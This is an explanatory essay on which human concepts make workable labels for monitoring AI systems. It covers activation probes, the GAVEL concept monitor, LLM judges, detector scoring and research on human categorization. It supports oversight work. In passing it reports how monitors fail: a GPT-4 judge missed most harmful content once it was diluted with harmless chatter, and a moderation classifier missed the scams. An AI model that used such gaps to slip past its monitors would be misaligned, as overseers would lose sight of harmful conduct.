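# Which Human Concepts Make Good Interfaces for Overseeing AI Systems

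## What it means to oversee an AI system through concepts

People who run AI systems mostly check on them using words. For example, a company writes a rule that its assistant must not deceive, threaten or help with crime. Someone labels past conversations with the same words, software looks for new cases, and a person reads what it finds. The words and their definitions make up a concept vocabulary, and how well the oversight works depends a good deal on which words it includes. Research on which words to choose comes from psychology, which has long studied how people sort things into categories, and from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks.

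A company that wants to know when its assistant threatens a user has to use the concept "threat" in four places: the written policy, the labels on example conversations, the detector, and the alert that a reviewer reads. Different people are usually responsible for each, and they may not mean the same thing by the word. As a running example, suppose the assistant works for a debt collector and writes to a customer, "Pay by Friday or we will report you to the tax office."

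### One word in four places

The policy comes first. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, gives "issuing threats" as an example of manipulating users against their own interests. It is unclear whether the tax-office sentence breaks such a rule, since a truthful notice about a real debt may not be manipulation. A threat in a horror game that the user asked for is probably allowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" but don't define these terms. The ban covers what customers do with the model, so a company that copied the wording to police its own assistant would have a rule about customers' behavior rather than the assistant's.

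Next, annotators (people, or sometimes models, who assign labels to examples) have to mark which conversations contain a threat. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) defined a threat for people rating news comments as "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group". The tax-office sentence is not a threat in that sense. OpenAI's free content classifier has a category "harassment/threatening" for harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards a target (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A report to the tax office might or might not count as serious harm.

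A label can also fail to show who made a threat. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has "Threat" as one of its twelve core categories. Nearly half of its 34,248 samples are user prompts with no reply, so any threat in those is the user's. Where there was a reply, human annotators labelled the dialogue as a whole, so a dialogue can be labelled "Threat" even if the user made the threat and the assistant refused. To address this, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the reply itself was unsafe in dialogues the annotators had called unsafe. In those dialogues, the dataset therefore relies on machine judgement for the assistant's own conduct, which is what our company cares about. Annotators could also mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution", which allows for degrees of membership in a category.

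The detector adds another meaning. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor out of 23 small concepts. One is "Threaten", which they define as intimidation through threats, for example of harm, legal or tax consequences, or urgent escalation. The tax-office sentence fits this definition, and so does one of their sample sentences, "If you don't come now I will get angry", which few people would call violent. To get training data, they gave a model sentences of this kind, told it to think about making threats while revising them, and recorded its internal state as it wrote. A detector trained on these recordings learns to recognize the model's internal state while it works on threatening text. Tests would have to show whether that state is any different when a frightened user pastes in a threat and asks for help answering it.

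The word's meaning may have shifted again by the time a reviewer reads the alert. GAVEL raises alarms using rules that combine concepts. The rule for tax scams requires "Threaten" and "Taxation", and the reviewer sees the rule and the passages that triggered it. Rozenfeld and colleagues typically apply a rule to the entire conversation, so a threat near the beginning and an unrelated remark about taxes near the end would be enough to trigger this one. GAVEL would flag our debt collector's message as a suspected tax scam.

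In human review at OpenAI, "threat" instead means danger from the user. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read flagged conversations in context and consider, among other things, whether the user may carry out an act of violence. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its guide for developers suggests filtering flagged content, routing it for review, or intervening with the accounts that submit it. If the debt collector suspended accounts whenever a conversation contained a threat, it would punish the customer who had received one.

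### How a machine detects a concept

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called activations. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, the list typically has three to eight thousand numbers. Activations encode the information the model has computed about the token in its context, but people can't interpret them just by looking at them.

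A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. Its builders collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model, and fit a boundary between the two sets of activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A cruder method subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones and treats the difference as the concept's direction. Probes add little computing time. The GAVEL detector, a small network that detects all 23 concepts at once, added about 0.2 milliseconds per token to the model's own 31.8. But a probe learns what the concept's word means only from the examples, so it can also learn to detect anything else that the positive examples share.

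Sparse autoencoders reverse the order, finding features in the activations first and leaving the naming until afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. A person or another model then reads the texts where a feature is strong and names it, for example "ultimatums". Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such networks are expensive to train and may never find the particular concept a policy needs.

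Concept bottleneck models are built to predict a set of named concepts first, then compute their answer from those concepts alone. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) write their version as two steps, c = g(x) and then y = f(c). For example, x could be the thousands of codes in a patient's record, c a concept such as "has anxiety", and y the outcome to predict. A doctor who sees that the model has the concept wrong can correct it, and the predicted outcome then changes too.

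A language-model judge reads the text of a conversation, along with a written instruction on what to look for, and returns a verdict. Changing the definition only requires editing the instruction. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their activation detector with GPT-4 as a judge, and the two did about equally well on plain conversations. When they diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that feed a user's delusions and to 15% for election propaganda, while the activation detector stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current judge might do better.

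### Scoring a detector

Suppose the company tests its detector on 600 conversations for which it already knows the answer. The counts here are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant threatened the user | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Assistant did not | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The true positive rate is the share of real threats that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags, here 10 out of 500, or 2%. Both depend on where the company sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more innocent conversations.

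AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three threatening conversations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the threatening conversation scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

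These figures depend on the test set as much as on the detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.98 or more for their nine kinds of misuse, with false positive rates between 0 and 2% on innocent conversations they designed to resemble the misuse. They also ran the monitor on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, and it flagged 0.8% of those from one collection and 8.8% of those from the other. At ten thousand innocent conversations a day, those rates would produce 80 and 880 false alarms.

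Threats may be hard for text classifiers too. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, "harassment/threatening" scored lowest of thirteen categories, at 0.637 on AUPRC, a related measure that also reflects how many alarms are genuine. The "sexual" category scored 0.950. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when the detector is equally good, so the gap may overstate the difficulty.

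### Who supplies the concepts

The early methods relied on concepts that people had already chosen. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) introduced testing with concept activation vectors. A user collects pictures of, say, stripes and trains a linear probe to detect stripes from an image classifier's activations. The user then measures the share of zebra pictures for which shifting the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the classifier's score for "zebra". Applied to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, the method showed that the model relied on a sign of more advanced disease when it graded mild cases. That test used the concepts doctors use for diagnosis. Kim considered this normal, remarking in the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* that experts in high-stakes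 fields "already have a list of concepts that they care about". Concept bottleneck models (Koh and colleagues, 2020) also needed training data already labelled with the concepts.

Lage and Doshi-Velez objected that same year that the labels often do not exist and take a lot of effort to collect, and that an opaque concept detector may miss what the user means by the concept. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, went further, arguing that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can sensibly try to align their values. In one of their examples, an image classifier had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, so the label looked right as long as wolves appeared with snow.

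### What a word has to do

A word that is to carry weight in monitoring has to meet four requirements.

1. People apply the word alike. Two annotators who read the same conversation should agree more often than chance would give.
2. The detector responds to what the word names. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the probe had picked up on suits and ties.
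3. The word keeps its meaning in new contexts. A definition for news comments may not suit a debt collector's assistant, let alone a role-play.
4. Knowing that the word applies helps decide what to do.

"Profanity" meets some of these and fails another. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of raters (African American, LGBTQ and a control group) rate the same 25,500 comments. Each specialized pool's average profanity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on only 0.8% of comments. A detector can also look for particular words, most of which are swear words in any context. But a profanity alert doesn't give a reviewer enough information to act. Anthropic lets businesses permit Claude to curse, so the reviewer has to look up the customer's settings before knowing whether anything went wrong.

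"Toxic" is nearly the opposite. A moderator who accepts that a comment is toxic has a reason to act on it, but the same pools differed by a point on more than 12% of comments. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of online discussions, reports only fair to moderate agreement, between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though annotators only had to judge whether a comment might be considered toxic.

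On the same comparison, "threat" looks better than either, with large disagreement on 0.5% of comments or fewer. Some of that is an artefact of the scales, because raters had three points for threats and four for toxicity, which leaves more room for a full-point gap on toxicity. Also, where threats are rare, raters agree mostly by answering no. The agreement further depends on a definition that covers only pain, injury and violence. If the debt collector adopted that definition, its annotators might well agree with one another, but they would not mark the tax-office message as a threat. The debt collector could widen the definition or add a separate term for pressure without violence, but it would then have to measure the agreement again.

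## How human categories behave

The debt collector hoped to fix the meaning of "threat" with a definition. That plan fits the classical view of categories, in which each category has a set of conditions that all its members fully meet and nothing else does (necessary and sufficient conditions). "Grandmother" works this way, since a grandmother is a woman whose child is a parent, and no one is partly a grandmother. If "threat" did too, annotators would only have to learn the conditions, and the tax-office message would either meet them or not. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people don't use most everyday words this way.

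### Good and bad examples

Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch had 209 students rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, such as fruit, furniture and weapons, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). The instructions explained that some reds are redder than others, and that a retriever is a "very doggy dog" while a Pekinese is less of one. The students had no trouble with the task. In nine of the ten categories, 95% gave the top-rated item a 1. When Rosch randomly split the students into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher.

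An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, traced typicality to shared attributes. When they asked people to list the attributes of category members, the most typical members shared the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories.

Rosch's 0.97 is a correlation between the average ratings of two groups, and individuals can agree much less than that. In a 1987 chapter, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou put the typical correlation between two individuals at about 0.5, according to a summary on the blog Academic Logbook (2012). Both figures can be right. If any two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the mean ratings of two groups of n people correlate at about nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 104 students in each half, an r of 0.5 gives 0.99,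 and even an r of 0.24 gives 0.97. A company could therefore get very stable labels for "threat" by averaging many annotators' ratings, and the one reviewer who reads an alert could still disagree with them.

### Borderline members

Rosch's scale put poor members and non-members together at 7, so it couldn't show whether people disagree about membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked for a yes or no. Thirty Princeton students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple, fruit", and judged them all again in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers. A company can't solve this by relying on a single careful annotator, because that annotator's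 answers may also change over time.

Twenty years later, Hampton reanalyzed 482 of these items in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998). For 324 of them, or two thirds, between 5% and 95% of the students had said yes. The researchers chose the items, so the proportion would be different for the things people meet in daily life. Typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in how many people said yes. The fitted equation was z = −2.91 + 0.57t, where t is typicality on a ten-point scale, adjusted for differences between the lists, and the normal curve converts z into the share of people who say yes. An item with a typicality of 4 gets a yes from about 26% of people, an item at 6 from about 70%, and an item at 8 from about 95%, so there is no point on the scale at which everyone switches from no to yes.

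Among the exceptions, fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, and more accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton suggested that typicality ratings depend more on appearance, and membership decisions more on what a thing really is. People rated fever a fairly typical disease, probably because they associate it with disease, although many didn't count it as one. These exceptions matter for anyone building a detector, because a message full of angry capitals may likewise seem typical of threats without threatening anything.

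### Categories made up for a purpose

Everyone has used the category "fruit" since childhood, but monitoring teams often need new categories, such as "messages that put improper pressure on a customer to pay". *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) examines categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". The members of such a category, such as a child, a dog and a blanket in the fire example, have little in common apart from the goal.

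Barsalou first gave twelve students eight sets of six items. They circled the members of each category and then ranked all six items from best to worst example. He measured agreement on each item as the difference between the number of students who circled it and the number who didn't, divided by twelve. Agreement averaged 0.97 in sets with only obvious members and non-members. On five items he had picked as unclear, such as moving to Reno to escape the Mafia, it averaged 0.17, which is what a split of seven to five gives. The students still ranked the items in much the same order, whether or not the set contained unclear cases. Barsalou concluded that people may share a ranking but be unsure where along it the category ends. If that holds for threats, a company may get more consistent answers by asking annotators which of two messages is more threatening than by asking whether each one is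 a threat. However, the study had only twelve students, and the rankings included items that plainly didn't belong, which makes agreement easier.

In another experiment, Barsalou compared made-up categories with familiar ones. When new students rated only items that others had offered as members, two people's ratings correlated at 0.56 on average for the made-up categories and 0.50 for the familiar ones, which is not a significant difference. But when people had to think of examples themselves, their answers varied more for the made-up categories. Twenty students each wrote down the first four examples that came to mind, and the resulting 80 answers per category included about 20 different examples for a familiar category and 37 for a made-up one. A team that asks two or three colleagues to write test cases for a new category will therefore probably miss many cases that others would have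 thought of.

### Prototypes, exemplars and context

Two families of models explain these results by similarity. In a prototype model, a person compares the item with a summary of the category and counts it as a member if the similarity passes a threshold. The summary need not match any real member, as Smith and Medin (1981) pointed out. In an exemplar model, the person compares the item with remembered members and adds up the similarities. Both account for typical and borderline members without a list of necessary conditions.

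A common formula for the similarity between an item x and a prototype p is

similarity = exp(−Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − pᵢ|)

Here xᵢ and pᵢ are the values of the item and the prototype on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight, or attention, that the person gives to that attribute. Similarity is 1 when the item and prototype are identical, and falls towards 0 as they differ more on attributes the person gives weight to. The probability of choosing one of two categories is the item's similarity to that category's prototype divided by the sum of its similarities to both prototypes.

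Suppose an annotator considers two attributes: whether a message names a bad consequence for the reader, and whether that consequence is violent. The prototype of a threat, A, has both and sits at (1, 1). The prototype of an ordinary business message, B, has neither and sits at (0, 0). The tax-office message names a consequence that isn't violent, so it sits at (1, 0), equally far from both prototypes, and its category depends on which attribute the annotator weights more heavily.

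| Weights (consequence, violence) | Similarity to threat | Similarity to ordinary message | Probability of "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | exp(−0.2) = 0.82 | exp(−0.8) = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | exp(−0.8) = 0.45 | exp(−0.2) = 0.82 | 0.35 |

The two rows use the same message and prototypes but different weights. An annotator who has just worked on tax scams might use the weights in the top row, and one who has been looking for violent users might use those in the bottom row. They would label the message differently even if they had the same idea of a perfect threat.

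In exemplar models, categorization also depends on which examples a person remembers. With equal weights of 0.5, an annotator who remembers three violent threats and three ordinary messages would give the tax-office message a 0.50 chance of being a threat. Suppose one of the violent threats were replaced by an earlier tax-office message that a supervisor had labelled as a threat. The similarities to the remembered threats would then be 0.61, 0.61 and 1, which add up to 2.21, against 1.82 for the ordinary messages, and the probability would rise to 0.55. The examples in an annotation guide can therefore move the boundary even when the written definition stays the same.

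Exemplar models also do better on categories that contain separate clusters. Rips and Collins (1993), whose work Hampton reviews, showed people graphs of populations with two peaks, such as the heights of a group of ten-year-olds and their fathers. People judged someone of average height more typical of the group than someone at one of the peaks, but less likely to belong to it. Remembered examples can explain the judgement of who belongs, which distance from an average can't. "Threat" may be a category of this kind, with violent threats in one cluster and legal or financial threats in another.

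Several experiments found that categories shift with context, as they would if the weights changed. Labov found in 1973 that people drew the line between cups and bowls differently depending on what they imagined the vessel was for. In 1984 Barsalou and Sewell asked American undergraduates to rate category members from points of view such as that of a French person, a business person or a hippie. Students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but ratings from different points of view had little in common. Asking people to label messages "as the customer would see them" might therefore increase agreement more than adding another paragraph of definition, though these experiments tested everyday categories and not safety labels.

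### Whether two people mean the same thing

Annotators who differ over a borderline case may still have the same concept and only be unsure about the case. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested whether the concepts themselves differ. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target, an animal for half of them and a US politician for the rest. Someone with the target "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, while agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62%.

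If a share p of people picks one of two options, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is always at least one half. So agreement of 33% can't be the plain share of matching answers, and 50% on the scale used may be better than chance. Since the 88% is a plain share, comparing the two figures may exaggerate how much people differ.

Marti and colleagues also used a statistical model that groups people who answer alike. The model favours fewer groups and allows for people answering inconsistently. With about a hundred people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) reports a weaker result for the same data, with a probability of 0.69 that a politician's name has more than one meaning and only 0.43 for an animal word. The number of meanings seems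 to depend a good deal on how the model is set up. The data were also judgements of similarity, and people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would probably still point to the same birds as finches.

The finding that participants misjudged how many people agreed with them is harder to explain away. After each answer, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. For most questions they guessed about two thirds regardless of the true figure, even when almost nobody agreed. An annotator's certainty that anyone would call a message a threat is therefore weak evidence that others would.

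In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) measured how much people's definitions of the same noun vary. They had 125 people define nine nouns in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned each definition into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and Durstewitz and Buehler then compared every pair of people. Their "sharedness" score, which is 1 when all definitions match, ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". Definitions of a rose and of a jacket would score about 0.67 against each other, so the usable part of the scale starts at about 0.67, and the range across nouns is wider than it looks.

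They also calculated "idiosyncrasy", the share of the variation in distances that comes from some people being consistently far from everyone else. It was between 65% and 73% for every noun. Each person wrote only one definition per noun, and it was used in all of that person's comparisons, so an oddly worded answer would look like a stable personal meaning. The percentages therefore can't be read as the share of a word's meaning that is private.

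In another of their tests, which is more relevant to labelling, participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of a word. For "plant", for example, they chose between an oak in a forest and an orchid in a pot. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted each choice from the person's own definition and were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using another participant's definition gave 60.6%, so knowing the person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points. If annotators are like these participants, asking them to write down what they mean by "threat" would tell the company little about how they will label messages.

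Using a language model as the annotator may hide this variation. In a follow-up paper, Durstewitz (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for its first three associations with 25 sensitive words, 20 times each. The distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's. The comparison is a little unfair, because running one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. Murthy and colleagues gave their models different personas, each with an age, a home town and a job, but none of the ten small models they tested reached human diversity. Those models are old now, but a company should still not take a model's consistency as a sign that people agree.

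### Odd numbers and explicit rules

The best-known reply from defenders of the classical view uses odd numbers. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated Rosch's rating task with strictly defined categories, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People still rated some members as better examples than others. Every odd number is completely odd, so typicality ratings can't prove that membership comes in degrees.

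Barsalou had also found that people rated some "things that can float" as better examples than others, even though the category has a clear condition for membership. He suggested two explanations. Some things may meet the condition more strongly or more often than others, as a sailboat floats more often than a basketball. Irrelevant traits may also sway people, so that someone with a stereotypical doctor's personality seems a better example of a doctor than a colleague with the same degree.

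The case for graded membership therefore rests mainly on McCloskey and Glucksberg, who asked about membership directly. Even their students' votes may have split because some didn't know what a lamprey is, or because they drew the line in different places. A company whose annotators disagree should find out which kind of disagreement it has. If some don't know whether a debt collector may lawfully report someone to the tax office, the company should tell them, but if they disagree about whether lawful pressure counts as a threat, it should give them a rule.

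Similarity also fails to explain some decisions. In 1989 Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza. Across this and similar questions, 63% put the object in the category that varies more in size, like pizza, but 69% thought it was more similar to the category with a fixed size. Hampton replied that categories can have different thresholds, so an object must be much closer to the prototype to count as a quarter than as a pizza. This lets the prototype model account for the results but makes it harder to refute.

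Hampton accepted that people classify prime numbers, triangles and grandmothers by rule. Institutions can also impose a rule on a fuzzy word. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, and customs officers could then apply the ruling regardless of their own opinion. But people may know a rule and not follow it. In an earlier experiment, Hampton described an animal that had zebra parents but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra. Some may have believed that a diet can change an animal's species, but the result is still a warning for anyone who writes annotation guides. An annotator may accept that a threat requires an intention to harm and still label a message a threat because it sounds menacing.

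### Which words are more stable

In the follow-up paper, Durstewitz used a public collection of word associations to calculate sharedness for 7,619 nouns, and concrete nouns scored somewhat higher than abstract ones. The correlation was only 0.166, so concreteness accounts for under 3% of the variation in sharedness. Choosing "knife" over "danger" is sensible, but the company still has to test "knife". In the nine-noun study, plants had no advantage over clothing or games, even though the meaning of "plant" might seem more fixed because plants are natural rather than defined by custom. The broadest word in each group had the lowest score.

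Marti and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked another 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but they split over whether he is interesting. Agreement wasn't limited to descriptions, since most also agreed that Trump is not humble. Durstewitz suggests future work on whether people agree more on words such as "cruel" and "dishonest", which combine a description with a judgement, than on words such as "good" and "wrong", which only judge. The answer would be useful for monitoring, where many of the important words combine the two.

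Technical terms are stable when they have an agreed definition, as "prime number" does. But biologists argue over the technical terms "species" and "gene", and in 2009 Levitis and colleagues found that behavioural biologists do not agree on what counts as behaviour. A definition also helps only as far as its own words are clear. If the debt collector defines a threat as a warning of "serious harm", its annotators have another graded term to interpret. They will have much less to argue about if the label is "says that the company will report the customer to an authority".

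## Choosing candidate words and their level of detail

The label "says that the company will report the customer to an authority" covers only one kind of threat. A company that described everything it worries about in this much detail would need hundreds of labels. The label "harmful" covers all of these concerns but gives a reviewer almost no information. The company needs some candidate words before it can choose a level of detail.

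### Where candidate words come from

The law is an obvious place to start, because a company has to obey it whatever its annotators think. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, for example, forbids collectors to threaten any action that they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. That rule would settle the case of the tax-office message for someone who knows the rules on reporting debtors and the company's actual plans, but a detector that reads only the conversation lacks this information. The company would have to split the legal concept in two, so that the detector looks for the assistant announcing a report to the authorities, and a person then checks whether the company can legally make that report and intends to.

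Published hazard taxonomies are ready-made lists of harm categories. Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4, for instance, checks for violations of a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Such lists save work, but they may leave out harms that a particular company worries about. When Rozenfeld and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on their nine kinds of misuse, it caught all of the anti-LGBTQ conversations and 99% of the racist ones, but none of the tax, romance or shopping scams.

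Domain experts know distinctions that outsiders miss, but they may not agree on them. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) cites earlier research in which expert train drivers varied widely in whether they judged a traffic scene dangerous and in their reasons. A vocabulary drawn from interviewing one fraud investigator may therefore not be shared by the rest of the profession.

Users vary even more. Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, gave 20 people the same 100 AI-generated pictures of people at work. The participants had 45 minutes to write down concepts describing how the pictures were alike or different, and produced 698 labels. Two of the researchers then merged synonyms such as "men" and "male", which left 343 concepts. About 60% of these each appeared on only one participant's list, and none appeared on all 20. The most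 common, "male", appeared on 15.

Nobody had asked the participants to agree, and stricter instructions would probably have produced more overlap. Each person's list of concepts was enough to tell nearly all the pictures apart, so even a simple set of pictures seems to allow many workable vocabularies.

The same figures give a rough idea of how many people to ask. Dividing the number of items seen once by the total number seen is a standard way to estimate how much of the next batch will be new. Here that is about 206 out of 698, so about 30% of what a twenty-first participant wrote would still be new. A company can find the candidates that people share, even though it can't collect them all. Only 24 of the 343 concepts appeared on at least five lists. CLIP, an early model that matches pictures with text, agreed at least moderately with human labels on 15 of these 24, but on only about a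 fifth of the concepts on a typical participant's list.

Language models can easily write long lists of candidate words. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 for the features that matter most for recognizing each class of object, and for the things people most often see around it. They then dropped candidates that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to the class name, or rarely showed up strongly in their images. These filters don't check whether different people would apply a word the same way, and the length limit would remove the label about reporting a customer to an authority. Asking what people often see around something is also risky in monitoring, because a model might answer "gift cards" for scams, and a detector for gift cards would flag people shopping for birthdays.

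### The basic level

People can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair, but they usually call it a chair. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) named this middle level the basic level and proposed that it is the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

To test this, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects named at three levels. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" got 3 attributes. "Table", "lamp" and "chair" got 9.0 on average, and narrower names such as "kitchen chair" got 10.3. Going from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds much more information than going from "chair" to "kitchen chair". Narrower categories are also harder to tell apart, because a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with other chairs.

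The basic level can depend on who is naming things. Anthropologists' work had suggested that "oak" and "maple" would be basic, but the students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as the basic level. "Bird" already had 11 attributes, and kinds of bird such as "eagle" averaged only 14.7. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert would have answered differently. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts, within their own field, used narrower names as often as basic ones and sorted things into the narrower categories just as fast. A reviewer who has spent years on fraud may therefore be comfortable with "tax-authority scam" where a general reviewer would think of "scam".

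How much weight to give the basic level is debatable. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) proposes it as one design constraint for systems that measure meaning in text, but adds that it should not override reliability. That seems right for monitoring too, because a word that comes naturally to reviewers is a good candidate, but annotators may still disagree about when it applies.

### Category utility

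Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, turned the idea of a most useful level into a formula. Their hypothesis was that categories are useful because they help people predict the features of things, and that basic-level categories do this best. The category utility of a category c is

P(c) × [Σ P(f|c)² − Σ P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of all items that belong to the category, P(f|c) is the share of its members that have feature f, and P(f) is the share of all items that have f. The probabilities are squared because the formula assumes that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. Suppose 90% of scams ask for money, and someone who knows only that a message is a scam guesses "asks for money" 90% of the time. They will make that guess and be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The first sum is the number of features a person can expect to guess correctly when they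 know the category, and the second is the number when they don't. Multiplying by P(c) gives more weight to common categories.

The table below applies this to 1,000 test conversations, using invented counts. The 400 harmful conversations include 200 scams, 40 of which are tax-authority scams.

| | Conversations | Asks for money or account details | Poses as someone else | Sets a deadline | Mentions tax | Category utility |
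|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 100 | |
| Harmful content | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 0.214 |
| Scam | 200 | 180 | 180 | 160 | 40 | 0.415 |
| Tax-authority scam | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 0.136 |

For "scam", the first sum is 0.9² + 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.2² = 2.30. For all conversations, the sum is 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.225. The difference is 2.075, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.415. "Harmful content" scores lower because the conversations it covers have little in common. "Tax-authority scam" predicts the features best, but it applies to only 4% of the conversations.

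The ranking depends on the counts. If 160 of the 200 scams came from people posing as the tax office, and the other shares stayed the same, "tax-authority scam" would score slightly higher than "scam" (0.54 against 0.53). A company should therefore do the calculation on its own traffic. A different list of features could also change the ranking.

A bigger problem for monitoring is that the formula undervalues rare categories. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks for help with a biological weapon. With four features, the category's utility could never exceed 0.0004, yet no company would drop it for that reason. Leaving out P(c) isn't a good fix, because "tax-authority scam" would then score higher than "scam", and even narrower categories would often score higher still. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) replaces the squares with mutual information,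 a measure of how much knowing the category reduces uncertainty about the features, but rare categories would still score low. Category utility helps in choosing between words for common events, but for rare and serious ones the company has to consider how much harm a missed case would do.

### Where messages differ from objects

Scams may have a basic level, but experiments on furniture don't show that they do. Rosch and colleagues found that objects in the same basic category have similar shapes and that people use similar movements to handle them. Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories* traces much of the basic level's special status to parts, such as a chair's legs and seat. A scam has no shape, and its steps may be spread over twenty messages in varying order.

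Messages also fit badly into a single hierarchy. Every kitchen chair is a chair, and every chair is furniture. But the tax-office message can be a threat, a payment reminder and a text about taxes at once, and none of these categories contains the others. Rosch and colleagues left "food" out of their experiments because it cut across too many other categories, and "threat" would have posed the same problem.

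Most participants in the picture study also avoided hierarchies. Fourteen of the 20 used what librarians call facets, which are separate aspects, each with its own set of values. One facet might be hair colour, with "brown" as a value, and another might be the background. For conversations, the facets could be what the assistant asks the user to do, how it behaves and what the topic is. The company can then choose a suitable level of detail within each facet, without needing one label for the whole conversation.

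### Small elements and rules

GAVEL, the monitor that Rozenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, follows this pattern, although they took the idea from computer security, where defenders share written rules for spotting attacks. They wanted elements that a company could recombine without retraining a detector. Their 23 elements fall into four groups.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directive to the user | Buy; Click/Enter; Download/Install; Go Somewhere; Grant/Approve; Provide/Give; Send/Transfer |
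| Task | Create Content; Build Trust; SQL Query Crafting |
| Behaviour | Engage Emotionally; Threaten; Spreading Hate Speech; Masquerade as Human; Sycophantic; Conspiratorial |
| Topic | Taxation; Incorrect SQL Syntax; Electoral Politics; Personal Information; Payment Tools; LGBTQ+; Ethnoracial Identity |

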